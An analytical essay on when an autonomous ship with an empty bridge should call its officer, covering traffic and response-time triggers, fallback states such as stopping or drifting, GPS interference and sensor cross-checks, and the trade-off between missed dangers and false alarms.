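Their simulations, in which AIM carried out its own suggestions, also show what can go wrong when a zone controls the steering. Wärtsilä did not yet intend this mode for use. In one crossing, the feeder had to give way to a chemical tanker, and only the feeder turned when both ships had zones of the same size. Doubling the tanker's zone made the tanker turn too, though COLREG required it to hold its course. In the overtaking trials, the ship being overtaken never kept its course and speed.

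A ship that uses its zone only to call an officer does not create this confusion, because the officer arrives, sees that the other ship is giving way, and does nothing. This is a good reason to keep the calling zone separate from the manoeuvring zone, and perhaps to make the manoeuvring zone depend on which ship has to give way, a question that Weber and colleagues also raise.

### How much traffic is too much

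The most conspicuous gap in B ZERO's list is the lack of a definition for heavy traffic, which requires an immediate takeover. The team left it undefined because the definition depends on how much the software can handle, which had not yet been tested. A large number of nearby ships can also overload the processors of the navigation equipment.

Fraunhofer CML's *News 3.23* (2023) reports that the partners have since tested the system in real runs, with cameras and short-range radars added to the ship's own sensors. It gives entering an area of heavy traffic as an example of what ends the watch-free period, but again gives no numerical limit. According to *Bernhard Schulte participates in the research and development project B ZERO*, from the shipowner Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement, the system is designed for the open sea, and the partners hope to extend it gradually to busier waters, where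 crews most need relief.

The simplest measure is the number of ships nearby. *Learning to Swim* proposes counting those within 12 miles, roughly the distance at which an observer can normally see them, on a scale that runs from fewer than five through 20, 55 and 115 to 200 or more. Twenty ships spread evenly over that area, about 450 square miles, would be nearly five miles apart. With 115, they would be about two miles apart, which hardly leaves room for a CPA of 1.5 miles. ABB's B0 proposal allowed no ships within 10 miles.

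But ships are rarely spread evenly. Twenty ships following one another along a lane may need no attention, while a handful of fishing boats working across the route can block every way out. The night passage would score near the bottom of the scale, even though the software needs help in exactly that kind of situation. A count also leaves out any boat the sensors miss.

The system would do better to count only the ships whose predicted CPA falls below the limit within, say, the next half hour, and call the officer when there are more than two or three. This count measures how many problems the software has to solve at once. It still leaves out the fishing boats, which may be no danger on the present course but become one as soon as the ship turns.

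A measure of the room left for manoeuvre would include them. The software already tests possible courses and speeds, so it could calculate what share of them keeps the ship clear of everything else. In the night passage that share had fallen to zero. If the alarm sounded at a fifth or a tenth, the officer would arrive while there were still safe options to choose from. The result depends on the software's assumptions about the other ships' next moves, and someone would have to find the right threshold by testing. Even so, this measure is the best candidate for a trigger, because room to manoeuvre is what the officer will need most on arrival.

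Researchers assess the risk of a waterway by counting how often ships entered each other's domains there, assuming that more entries mean more collisions. A planner could use those counts to mark busy stretches in advance as unsuitable for alarm-only navigation. The crew would then mostly take over for heavy traffic at scheduled times, and the alarm would call them only when traffic was unexpectedly heavy.

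### Limits of the system and limits of the ship

The B ZERO team calls its list an operational design domain. In the MASS Code, IMO applies that term to a single system or function, and the domain includes internal conditions, such as a failed component, as well as weather and location. The operational envelope applies to the whole ship and has to allow for breakdowns that the designers could reasonably foresee.

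Suppose the wind rises to force 8 while the bridge is empty. The navigation system has left its design domain, but the ship is still within its envelope because it carries officers who can navigate in a gale. Under the Code, this is a degraded state. The alarm sounds, the officer takes over, and the voyage continues. If the ship cannot stay within its envelope, perhaps because nobody can take over, it must enter a fallback state. A ship outside its envelope that has not reached a fallback state is in an unsafe state.

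An alarm at the edge of the design domain therefore leaves another layer of protection, while one that sounds only at the edge of the envelope leaves little more than the fallback state. The Code's examples of alerts also include one for when the ship cannot enter a fallback state.

B ZERO's list mixes limits that the Code would separate. The traffic and visibility limits concern the navigation system's abilities, so they belong in its design domain. The limit on rolling has as much to do with the hull and cargo, and the limit on late arrival looks like the owner's decision about how to run the ship, so both fit better in the envelope. The Code also expects designers to base each design domain on a risk assessment, and a questionnaire and two workshops are a reasonable start on one. But a system can't detect "heavy traffic" until the term is defined.

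### Who may change the limits

The B ZERO partners agreed that the master and selected officers should be able to adjust limits on a continuous scale, such as those for wind, visibility and rolling. The project would supply default values for most of them. A roll that is harmless on one ship may shift the cargo on another, and a master knows the ship and crew better than a software company does. Masters already specify passing distances in their standing orders, and in crowded water an officer may have to accept a smaller CPA than on the open ocean.

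However, the limits exist because the software can be tested only in some conditions. Showing that it copes with wind up to force 8 and visibility down to three miles doesn't show that it copes with force 9 or one mile. A master with a tired crew has a strong motive to relax a limit that keeps waking people up, and also decides which waters to mark as unsuitable. *Learning to Swim* acknowledges that so much freedom brings a matching responsibility and leaves room for human error.

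The effects of changing a limit can also be hard to foresee. Weber and colleagues gave AIM the same encounter with TCPA settings of 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes. The program suggested different types of manoeuvre, rather than the same turn made more sharply when it started later. They conclude that ships with different settings will be hard for others to predict.

The sensible compromise is to let the master tighten a limit at any time but relax it only as far as the tested value. The MASS Code gives some support for this, since a change in the assumptions behind a ship's approved way of operating means repeating the relevant part of the risk assessment. The freedom to tighten should apply only to the limits for calling the crew. A master who raises the CPA for a call from 1.5 to two miles gets more alarms, some of them needless, but nobody else is affected. If the same setting also controls the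 steering, the ship may start turning away, as the tanker did, from vessels that expect it to hold its course.

### Triggers beyond fixed numbers

Limits designed for the ocean do not suit every waterway. On the Rhine, where the banks are a few hundred metres apart, a CPA limit of 1.5 miles would set off the alarm for every passing barge, so a system that calls the crew there will need limits in metres and seconds. Argonics' *Kollisionsvermeidung in der Binnenschifffahrt basierend auf Radar und der Integration weiterer Sensorik* (2026) describes a German project that combines radar with other sensors to help inland vessels avoid collisions. The project aims for level 3 on the Rhine navigation commission's scale, "conditional automation", in which the system performs all the navigation tasks and the human must respond when called to help.

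The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) covers shore operators who stay on standby until the system asks them to intervene. It distinguishes five scenarios by who detects the hazard and whether the system has a solution:

- The system detects the hazard, and the operator approves its proposal.
- The system detects the hazard, and the operator rejects its proposal.
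- The system detects the hazard but has nothing to propose.
- Only the operator detects the hazard.
- Nobody detects it.

B ZERO's evaluation call covers the first two, and the night passage is an example of the third. The fourth depends on someone happening to be watching. When the bridge is empty and the officer is asleep, a hazard the system overlooks falls into the fifth.

Giving the system more kinds of hazard to recognise can shrink that last group. Distances and wind speeds are easy to compare with a limit, but some dangers depend on what an object means. A small boat flying the flag for divers may have an acceptable CPA, yet there may be people in the water well away from it. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) explores using vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to recognise such hazards from camera pictures and choose a safe manoeuvre. A trigger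 based on such a model has no figure that a master could adjust or a surveyor could read off a table. To approve it, an authority would have to test it on a large collection of scenes and decide how many missed hazards to accept.

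## Whether the officer can arrive in time, and what the ship does if not

An alarm can sound at exactly the limit its designers chose and still leave the officer too little time to respond. To prevent this, SINTEF's condition for an empty bridge is that the response deadline must exceed the maximum response time. Rødseth and colleagues count the response as complete only when the person has reached the controls, has gained situational awareness and is ready to act.

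The maximum response time is the longest the officer may need, and the deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe. An officer who usually responds in three minutes but occasionally takes 12 has a maximum response time of at least 12 minutes. Whichever function fails first sets the deadline. If the navigation software can cope for half an hour but a failing generator will black out the ship in five minutes, the officer has five minutes.

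### How long a response takes

Rødseth and colleagues suggest allowing about one minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task, and about 20 minutes for someone who is asleep. A year earlier, *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) allowed up to two minutes for a person at the controls but doing other work, and up to 10 for a person elsewhere, possibly asleep. The estimate for a sleeping officer doubled in a year, although both papers came from SINTEF and share an author. Neither paper measured response times. The 2020 figures come from experience of conventional shipping, and both papers give their numbers as rough indications.

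The papers also measure their deadlines from different moments. The 2020 deadline runs from when the automation detects a possible problem, and the 2021 deadline runs from the alert. If the software tries out courses for four minutes without success and then sounds the alarm, the 2020 deadline includes four minutes that the officer cannot use, so it is safer to count from the alarm.

An operator ashore doesn't have to climb stairs to reach the controls, but may have to break off other work, and Fjørtoft and Rødseth allow up to two minutes for that. Even a person already at the controls needs time. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a first experiment on highly automated inland vessels, which suggested that takeovers would take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

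Calling a second person lengthens the response. If the system waits two minutes for the officer on call before it wakes the master, who needs 10 minutes to respond, the ship has to stay safe for 12.

### A call 12 minutes before the closest point

Suppose an alarm sounds at a TCPA of 12 minutes, B ZERO's limit when the ship itself must give way. Assume also that an avoiding turn works only if it starts at least four minutes before the closest point of approach, though the real figure varies with the ship, its load and the encounter.

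The officer then has eight minutes before the last chance to turn. A survey of master mariners gave a response time of three minutes, which leaves five to spare. An officer who needs 10 minutes is ready two minutes too late to turn, and one who needs 20 is ready eight minutes after the ships have met.

To leave enough time, the alarm has to sound when the TCPA equals the response time plus four minutes. The distances below are for ships on a collision course. A relative speed of 30 knots might occur when two ships meet head-on, and 17 knots is the relative speed in the night passage.

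| Response time | TCPA at which the alarm must sound | Distance at 30 knots | Distance at 17 knots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 2.5 miles | 1.4 miles |
| 3 minutes | 7 minutes | 3.5 miles | 2.0 miles |
| 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 7 miles | 4.0 miles |
| 20 minutes | 24 minutes | 12 miles | 6.8 miles |

These are minimum figures, because a turn four minutes before the closest point is nearly an emergency manoeuvre. The ships in the Norwegian AIS data took avoiding action 18 to 20 minutes before that point on average. An officer who needs 20 minutes to respond and wants to turn 18 minutes before the closest point must be called 38 minutes before it, when ships closing at 30 knots are still 19 miles apart.

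The officer would have more time in the night passage. If the alarm sounded as soon as the radar picked up the westbound ship, at a TCPA of 32 minutes, even an officer who needed 20 minutes would be ready 12 minutes before the closest approach and eight minutes before the last chance to turn. That margin depends on the alarm sounding when there is no acceptable manoeuvre, a trigger that B ZERO's published list does not include.

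### What an earlier alarm demands

Moving the alarm from 12 minutes to 24 is easy in software, but the ship then has to detect and track the other vessel at twice the distance. Radar and AIS can usually do this with a large ship 12 miles away. Cameras add little at that range. COLREG only requires a large ship's masthead lights to be visible at six miles, so at night a camera may be unable to confirm the radar echo.

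Small boats are the harder case. Suppose a ship making 15 knots meets a wooden fishing boat that has no AIS and is approaching at five knots. To give 24 minutes' warning, the radar would have to detect the boat at eight miles. If the echo first appears at four miles, the two vessels are 12 minutes from meeting, whatever limit the designers have set, and the officer again has eight minutes at most. An officer who needs 10 or 20 minutes to reach the bridge would arrive too late, so either the software must avoid the boat without help or the officer must be awake and near the bridge.

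Prediction also gets worse with distance. If the system misjudges the direction of two ships' relative motion by one degree, its predicted CPA will be wrong by about 0.2 miles when they are 12 miles apart, and by half as much at six miles. To be sure of catching the same dangerous encounters, the designers would have to raise the CPA limit as well as the TCPA limit, and the alarm would sound for more ships that were going to pass safely.

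Most ships have not yet taken any action 24 minutes before the closest point of approach. If the average ship turns at 18 to 20 minutes, an alarm at 24 minutes will wake the officer for many encounters that the other ship was about to resolve. The software could prevent some of these alarms by turning its own ship earlier, but only when that ship has to give way.

A cheaper remedy is to shorten the officer's response time. The first call could ask the officer only to come to the bridge and stay there, while the software keeps control. Once there, the officer needs about a minute to take over, so the takeover alarm can be delayed until a TCPA of five minutes. The early call still interrupts sleep, but it can be based on a rough prediction, since a mistake only brings someone to the bridge unnecessarily. Owners could also start by relying on alarms only in the daytime, when the officer on call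 is awake. On SINTEF's figures, an officer doing paperwork in an office near the bridge can meet deadlines that a sleeping officer would miss by 15 minutes.

### Whether the system can know its deadline

The condition assumes that the system can calculate how long it will cope, and Fjørtoft and Rødseth explain how it might. They divide the situations a ship can meet into those the automation can handle alone, those it might be able to handle, and those that need a human. They then treat an encounter as a chain of situations, each with a minimum duration. In their example, values of visibility, CPA and TCPA separate the situations, and the ship moves to a more serious one when, for instance, the CPA falls below one mile.

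To find the deadline, the system considers every chain that leads from the present situation to the point where the ship must enter a fallback state. It adds up the durations along each chain and takes the smallest total:

response deadline = min over all chains (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

If one chain takes 15 minutes and then five, and another takes three and then four, the deadline is the shorter total, seven minutes, however unlikely that chain is.

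The method fails when nobody knows in advance whether the automation will find a solution, because the situation then has no definite duration. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest either giving the software a time limit, after which it must call the operator, or requiring a human to supervise from the start. Only the time limit allows the bridge to be empty. They argue that either change gives every situation a definite deadline.

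However, the deadline is definite only within the model. The durations depend on what other ships do, and Rødseth and colleagues cite the difficulty of predicting this as a reason to keep a human available. But that human can arrive in time only if the system has calculated the deadline correctly, which requires the same prediction.

Suppose two ships approach on opposite courses at 15 knots each and will pass 1.6 miles apart, just outside B ZERO's limit, so no alarm sounds. When they are 3.2 miles apart, the other ship reaches a corner of its planned route and turns 60 degrees towards the first. The CPA falls from 1.6 miles to zero, and the ships will now collide in a little over seven minutes. The alarm sounds at once, but the first ship needs four of those minutes for its own turn, which leaves the officer just over three.

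In open water the software would turn the ship itself, and the officer would not need to come. The deadline matters where other vessels or shallow water leave no room to turn. There, a designer who wanted certainty would have to assume that any ship nearby might turn towards this one at any moment. With a 20-minute response and a closing speed of 30 knots, the system would have to call the officer whenever a ship came within 12 miles, on any course. That is close to the 10 miles in ABB's B0 proposal, and it would mean the bridge could be left unattended only where there were almost no other ships. If the officer needed one minute, the radius would be 2.5 miles.

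Rødseth and colleagues suggest making other ships more predictable through rules better suited to automation and new exchanges of information between ships. If the other ship had transmitted its planned route, the software could have predicted the turn. But many fishing boats would presumably send nothing, and a crew can always depart from its plan. Until such exchanges are common, a calculated deadline has some chance of being too late, and whoever approves the ship should ask how large that chance is.

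### When nobody responds in time

Even a correct deadline is no help if the officer is ill or does not hear the alarm. Car designers have faced the same problem. Their scale of automation has a "conditional automation" level much like the Rhine commission's. Inagaki and Sheridan, whose 2019 critique Fjørtoft and Rødseth cite, objected that this level did not state what happens if the driver fails to respond. They wanted to add a level or redefine this one, so that the automation must bring the car to a minimum risk condition if the driver does not respond in time.

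Their objection is hard to answer. A back-up plan does no harm if the driver responds, but without one, a car whose driver does not respond may have nobody in control. The same applies to a ship whose designers assume that the officer will come. A car can often pull onto the hard shoulder, out of the traffic, but a ship has no such place to stop at sea.

SINTEF's researchers prefer the term "minimum risk condition" to the engineers' older phrase "fail to safe" because a ship at sea with a stopped engine may not be safe. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) likewise describes a state that is only as safe as possible, and recommends that ships be able to enter that state at any time.

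In the MASS Code, IMO calls this a fallback state. It comes between the degraded state, in which the ship is still within its operational envelope, and the contingency plan, which takes effect if the ship deviates further than any fallback state covers. The contingency plan might mean waking the whole crew, warning nearby ships by radio or asking for a tug.

Under the Code, designers should define in advance what triggers each fallback state, what the ship then does and how it recovers, and all of this must be testable. A fallback state should not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. A record attached to the ship's safety certificate lists the fallback states and any order in which the ship is to try them.

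These provisions largely meet Inagaki and Sheridan's objection, but they tie the fallback to the ship leaving its envelope and do not expressly mention an unanswered alarm. The envelope includes the division of tasks between people and systems, so an officer who fails to come presumably takes the ship outside it. Owners should make this explicit by including "no response within" a stated number of minutes in the list of triggers.

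The Code calls for "ample time" before a person takes over, but IMO gives no figure for it. That is reasonable in a code for cargo ships of many sizes and types, but a surveyor cannot check compliance without a figure. A flag state could require the owner to measure response times in unannounced night drills and show that the deadline exceeds the slowest by a fixed margin, since an officer who needs all the available time does not have ample time.

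### Stopping

Fjørtoft and Rødseth give a full stop as their example of a fallback and consider it the best option if nothing else is possible. In Rødseth and colleagues' scheme, the automation keeps control while it waits for the operator. If the deadline passes, the ship enters the minimum risk condition, for instance by stopping and holding its position.

Whether a stop helps depends on when it begins. In the night passage, the software had rejected every change of speed because each would have brought another vessel, even if only a fishing boat, within a mile. A fallback can accept a closer pass because it only has to prevent a collision. If both ships hold their course and speed, the northbound ship will reach the point where their tracks cross in about 29 minutes and the westbound ship in about 34. The northbound ship is assumed to slow at a steady rate from 12 knots, taking 10 minutes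 and one mile to stop.

If the ship begins stopping at once, it comes to rest nearly five miles short of the crossing point, and the westbound ship passes far ahead. If it first waits 24 minutes for the officer, it comes to rest on the crossing point just as the westbound ship arrives. Slowing down a little is no safer, because at about 10¼ knots from the start, the two ships also reach the crossing point together.

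A late stop can therefore turn a pass at 0.7 miles into a collision. The time needed for the fallback reduces the time the officer has to respond, so if the ship takes 10 minutes to stop, the choice between waiting and stopping has to come early. If the officer arrives after the stop has begun, the ship is already losing speed and responding less and less to the rudder.

Stopping is also risky when the other ship has to give way. The other ship may already have turned to pass behind this one, toward the water where it is about to stop. In a busy lane, a stopped ship also obstructs the vessels behind it.

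### Drifting

A stopped ship drifts with the wind and current unless it can anchor or hold its position with thrusters. A drifting ship may turn side-on to the waves and roll heavily. With plenty of deep water on all sides, this can be acceptable for hours, so drifting is a reasonable fallback on an ocean passage in calm weather. A ship drifting at two knots towards a shore 10 miles away has five hours before it reaches land, but a ship one mile away has only half an hour, which is barely more than a sleeping officer may need.

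Under COLREG, a drifting ship is still under way and may have to give way to an approaching ship. It is exempt only if exceptional circumstances leave it unable to manoeuvre, and it must then show special lights or shapes. A fallback that stops the engine should therefore include a way to signal the ship's condition, because officers on other ships will otherwise see only a vessel that does not react.

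### Holding course

Keeping the same course and speed has the advantages that other ships can predict it, the rudder keeps working, and a stand-on ship is supposed to do it anyway. It may be the best fallback in the night passage. The ships would pass 0.7 miles apart, which breaches the one-mile limit but avoids a collision. Ships in the Norwegian data passed at 0.6 miles on average.

The margin is thin, though, because the standard for radar tracking allows an error of 0.3 miles, so the true distance could be only 0.4 miles. The northbound ship would also be failing in its duty to give way, and the westbound officer, seeing no reaction, might make an unexpected turn. Holding course is wrong if the CPA is close to zero and the other ship has no duty to move, or if the route is about to bend around a shoal. Holding course is therefore safe only up to a definite point, such as the next corner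 of the route, and the system needs another fallback after that.

### Anchoring

The Code provides that a ship should be able to anchor automatically or by remote command during a fallback state. An anchor stops a ship from drifting, but only in fairly shallow water where the seabed holds the anchor. A ship that follows B ZERO's limits would seldom be in such water with an empty bridge, since it calls the officer when 50 metres or less remain under the keel. Before anchoring, the ship must also be clear of seabed cables and pipelines and must slow down, because an anchor dropped at speed may drag or break its chain.

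For an ocean-going ship, anchoring is mostly a last resort. A ship that has lost its engine may drift for hours into shallower water and anchor before it reaches the shore. Anchoring is more useful on short coastal routes, where planners can mark suitable anchorages in advance.

Any fallback must still work after the failure that triggers it. A ship without engine power cannot reverse its propeller to stop, and after a blackout it may be unable to hold a steady course. Under the Code, machinery and electrical power should therefore be able to support the ship's fallback states.

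### Choosing a fallback without the officer

No single fallback suits a whole voyage. For some stretches, the planners can choose one beforehand, such as drifting in the open ocean or anchoring in a sheltered bay. Close to other ships, the right choice depends on the traffic at that moment, and the software may have raised the alarm because it could not handle that traffic.

*Foundation models on the bridge* covers the time between the alarm and the human takeover. Its premise is that stopping to wait for a human is not always possible and can add to the danger. A vision-language model therefore either picks one short, cautious movement from up to 15 paths that a separate program has checked for open water, or holds the vessel's position. The operator can override it at once with a joystick. The fastest useful models took less than 10 seconds, and the whole sequence worked in a live run in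 a harbour.

That result transfers poorly to a cargo ship. The test vessel was a small research craft in sheltered water that started from rest and moved at one knot in this mode, so it never had to slow down from 12 or 15 knots. The system also chose once per alarm and did not revise its choice as the scene changed, which is tolerable for seconds but not for the 10 or 20 minutes that a sleeping officer may need. When the model returned no answer, the vessel held its position with thrusters, which most cargo ships cannot do.

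Øie and colleagues considered three uncrewed ships run from shore by one navigator and one engineer. They recommend that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the other two into a minimum risk condition, so that the operators can deal with the ship in trouble. All three should enter a minimum risk condition if the control centre becomes unavailable, for example in a power cut. But if that condition is a full stop, an emergency on one ship will leave the other two stopped in traffic. It would often be better for them to hold course under automatic control, provided their software can avoid other vessels and their response deadlines are longer than the emergency is likely to last.

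## Alarms that never sound and alarms that sound too often

A ship enters a fallback state only after its software detects a problem. If the software misses the problem, no alarm sounds in the cabin and the ship continues at 12 knots. On a conventional bridge, the officer or lookout may notice what the instruments miss. When the bridge is empty, nobody is there to notice, and the crew may not learn of the problem until the ship collides with something.

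An alarm can fail to sound because no sensor detects an object, the navigation system reports a wrong but plausible position, the designers did not foresee the situation, or the alarm is broken. A more sensitive system misses fewer dangers but makes more needless calls, and crews who get many of these stop taking calls seriously.

### Objects that no sensor detects

If the radar in the night passage had missed two of the fishing boats, the software might have found a gap, turned into it and sounded no alarm. An undetected object can thus lead the software to carry out a manoeuvre when it should be calling the crew.

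Some objects go undetected because software removes them. Radar sets filter out echoes from waves, and the filter can remove a small boat as well. Near land, tracking programs use a mask that discards everything on the shore or the dock. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues, 2025) notes that an imprecise mask makes it hard to track objects close to the dock, especially kayaks, which are small and stay near it. The team mapped the dock more precisely with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and used camera images to avoid mapping moored boats as part of the dock. The better map improved tracking in recordings of a kayak and a day cruiser on a collision path with a prototype ferry.

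A shipowner would want to know what share of small boats the sensors detect, at what distance and in what sea. Dalhaug and colleagues' recordings come from a docking area, so they cannot supply that figure for a cargo ship at sea. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) cannot supply it either. It evaluates a method that compares the type of vessel a camera recognises with the way the vessel moves, in order to expose uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary vessels. Its detection rates come from a week of American AIS data standing in for radar, so the test leaves out small craft that do not broadcast, as well as radar noise and lost echoes. According to the paper, the rates should not be treated as estimates of performance in the field. The omission of small craft is serious for a ship with an empty bridge, because those are the boats it is most likely to miss.

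Other warnings reach a ship only as sound, such as the horn of another ship in fog or a radio call that its worried officer may make. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate either, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). Until they can, an alarm has to call the officer to the bridge when fog reduces visibility below the set limit.

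### False positions

Jamming drowns out the weak signals from navigation satellites, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver keeps working but reports the wrong position. B ZERO's limits include a call for the crew to take over if GPS fails, which should catch jamming but not necessarily spoofing, because the equipment has not failed.

Jamming and false signals often occur together. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) that jamming first makes a receiver lose the true signals. The receiver then searches for anything that resembles them and locks onto a stronger false signal.

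A false position mainly defeats the alarms that depend on the chart, such as those for shallow water ahead, distance off the track, or waters marked as unsuitable. It need not affect the alarm for closest point of approach (CPA), because a ship can calculate the CPA from its own radar. False positions also corrupt AIS broadcasts, so another vessel may appear in the wrong place or seem to be on a collision course when it is not.

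Such interference is now common. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* reports that Windward, a maritime intelligence company, counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. They affected 124,235 vessels, about 12% more than in the previous quarter.

The worst episodes have come during wars. On 28 February 2026, as the first American and Israeli strikes hit Iran, interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, CNN). Some ships' systems showed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant. By 3 March, Lloyd's List Intelligence had logged 1,735 interference events, which affected 655 vessels and typically lasted three to four hours each.

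A measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had recorded 30 cases of GPS interference in the Baltic by August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026). On 29 July, a cargo ship between Gdańsk and Gotland had no proper GPS signal for a full day. The autopilot stopped working, and someone had to steer by hand with the magnetic compass.

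Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference, which together cost close to $100 million. Three accidents are few compared with thousands of incidents a day, but most of the affected ships presumably had an officer on the bridge who could look out of the window, so the figures are weak evidence of how a ship with an unattended bridge would fare. Where jamming lasts for hours, even an alarm that works perfectly would keep the officer on the bridge, so planners should mark those waters in advance as unsuitable for alarm-only navigation.

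### Checking one sensor against another

A crude false position is easy to detect. On 29 January 2026, interference off Los Angeles made the reported positions of at least seven ships jump. The ships all reached port safely, and the local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) shows the track of a container ship whose reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. A program can reject any position that would have required an impossible speed.

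A slow drift passes that test. If a false signal moves the reported position sideways by a tenth of a mile every ten minutes, the ship seems to be in an ordinary current of 0.6 knots. The autopilot corrects for the imaginary current, and after an hour the ship is 0.6 miles off its track while the chart shows it on track. To detect the error, the system needs a second position that does not depend on satellites.

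Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark built such a check for autonomous vessels in coastal waters. Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, automate what navigators did for centuries, which was to fix their position from the coast and the buoys. The software first extracts the shoreline from a radar scan and tries different positions and headings on the electronic chart until the two shorelines fit. For each trial position, every radar point gets a score of the form

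score = a · e^(−d²/2σ²) + b

where d is the distance from the point to the nearest charted shoreline and σ reflects the usual error. The score is high when the point falls on the shore. The small constant b prevents one stray echo, perhaps from a passing ship, from ruling out the right position. The software multiplies the scores of all the points and chooses the position with the highest result. It then refines this position by matching buoys and beacons on the radar to those on the chart.

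The monitor compares the radar position with the satellite position. Because radar positions are imprecise, it tests whether a persistent offset explains a run of recent differences better than random error does. If each radar position has a typical error of 50 metres, a single difference of 40 metres is within that error, but an average difference of 40 metres over 25 independent readings is four times the expected error of the average (50 ÷ √25 = 10 metres). The monitor can then raise an alarm long before the ship is half a mile off course.

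To test the method, Dagdilelis and colleagues added a simulated false signal to data recorded among the islands south of Funen, and the method detected it in time. However, the team calibrated the radar method with satellite positions, for lack of a better reference at sea, and the method needs a coast or buoys within radar range. On the open ocean, a ship would have to rely on its compass and its measured speed through the water. Errors in a position calculated that way grow by the hour, although there are also fewer obstacles on the open ocean.

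This kind of self-monitoring suits a ship where the person on call is in a cabin or ashore, because it produces a definite event that can trigger the call. It works only if the two sources are independent. The electronic chart, the AIS set and the autopilot may all take their position from one receiver, and if that receiver is wrong, they will all use the same wrong position. The Swedish Maritime Administration, as Dagens PS reports, advises ships in the Baltic to have at least two independent ways of fixing their position. It has also observed disturbances in radar there, so a second source may be unreliable too.

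The same principle helps with other ships. If AIS shows a tanker three miles ahead and the radar shows nothing there, either the broadcast is false or the radar has a fault. B ZERO's comparison of measured and expected depth is a similar check. However, an alarm for every mismatch would sound too often in waters full of small boats without AIS. The system has to limit its alarms to mismatches that could matter, such as a large ship that AIS places near the planned route but radar does not show.

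### Situations the designers did not foresee

Even when the sensors work perfectly, the software may be unable to interpret what they show. Programs that recognise vessels in camera images learn a limited set of categories, and a burning ship or a diver's flag may fit none of them. The deeper difficulty, according to *Foundation models on the bridge*, is that a program trained on examples has no written list of what it can do, because its abilities depend on what its training data contained. The system can compare the wind with a limit of force 8, but it has no similar measure of how far a scene differs from what it has learned.

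That paper proposes a two-stage monitor. A fast program compares each camera image with earlier operating experience and flags anything unfamiliar, and a slower vision-language model then interprets what was flagged. The evidence that the fast stage works at sea comes from a small experiment. The design also has a basic limitation, because being unfamiliar is not the same as being dangerous. The monitor might call the officer needlessly when a ship passes its first offshore wind farm, yet miss the danger when an ordinary-looking tug is towing a barge on a long, nearly invisible line. The monitor will improve as a ship gathers experience, but the first voyages on a new route may bring many calls.

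### Faults in the alarm itself

After the software recognises a danger, its signal still has to pass through a network to a panel and a loudspeaker in the cabin. Any of these can fail, and people can disable them. Riviera, a maritime news publisher, describes two British accidents that involved the watch alarm. When the cargo ship *Priscilla* grounded in the Pentland Firth in 2018, the watch alarm was off and the lone watchkeeper had been watching music videos. In the other, a workboat's watchkeeper fell asleep, the watch alarm was defective, and no other alarm woke him before the boat hit a sandbank.

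Watchkeepers ashore noticed *Priscilla* heading for danger and called the ship, though the officer responded too late. A ship with no one on the bridge may also get such a warning, but it will need some way to relay the radio call to the cabin.

Engineers guard against a failed alarm with a heartbeat, a short signal that the navigation system sends to the cabin panel every few seconds. The panel sounds if the signal stops. It needs its own power supply so that it can still sound in a blackout. A heartbeat shows only that the system is running, not that its output is correct, so the sensor cross-checks are still necessary.

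Self-monitoring also creates alarms. On one cruise ship, a heartbeat alarm from the ballast water treatment system sounded 56,058 times in six months, more than any other alarm.

### Why most calls will be needless

Dangerous encounters are rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly call the officer needlessly. Suppose a ship has 1,000 encounters with other vessels, and 10 of them need a human. If the monitor catches 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, it makes on average 9.5 needed calls and 49.5 needless ones, so about 16% of its calls are needed.

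If p is the share of encounters that need a human, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then

share of calls that are needed = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Since p is small, the result depends far more on f than on s. The first three rows below show how one monitor might behave at different thresholds, and the last row shows a better monitor. All figures are invented and given per 1,000 encounters.

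| Monitor | Needed calls | Missed encounters | Needless calls | Share of calls needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99 | 9% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 8 | 2 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 66% |

If the ship has ten encounters a night, the monitor in the first row wakes someone about four times a week and misses an encounter that needs a human about once in 200 nights. In a fleet of 100 such ships, the monitors would miss one about every other night. Most of these misses would not end in a collision, but the fleet would regularly depend on the other ship keeping clear or on the two passing safely by luck.

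With two sensors, there is still a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose radar and a camera each miss 10% of dangerous encounters and wrongly flag 5% of the others, with independent errors. If either can set off the alarm, the system misses 1% of dangerous encounters but wrongly flags nearly 10% of the others. If both must agree, it wrongly flags only 0.25% but misses 19%. In practice the errors are not independent, because a dark night and a rough sea can hide a low wooden boat from both sensors. The system will then miss more than 1% even if either sensor can set off the alarm.

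Safety also depends on how the officer responds to alarms. If the monitor catches 95% of dangerous encounters and the officer responds properly to 98% of calls, together they handle 93% of the encounters. A more sensitive monitor might catch 99%, but if the extra false calls lower the officer's rate of proper responses to 93%, together they handle only 92%, and the ship is slightly less safe. The effect of false alarms on the crew is therefore as important as the quality of the sensors.

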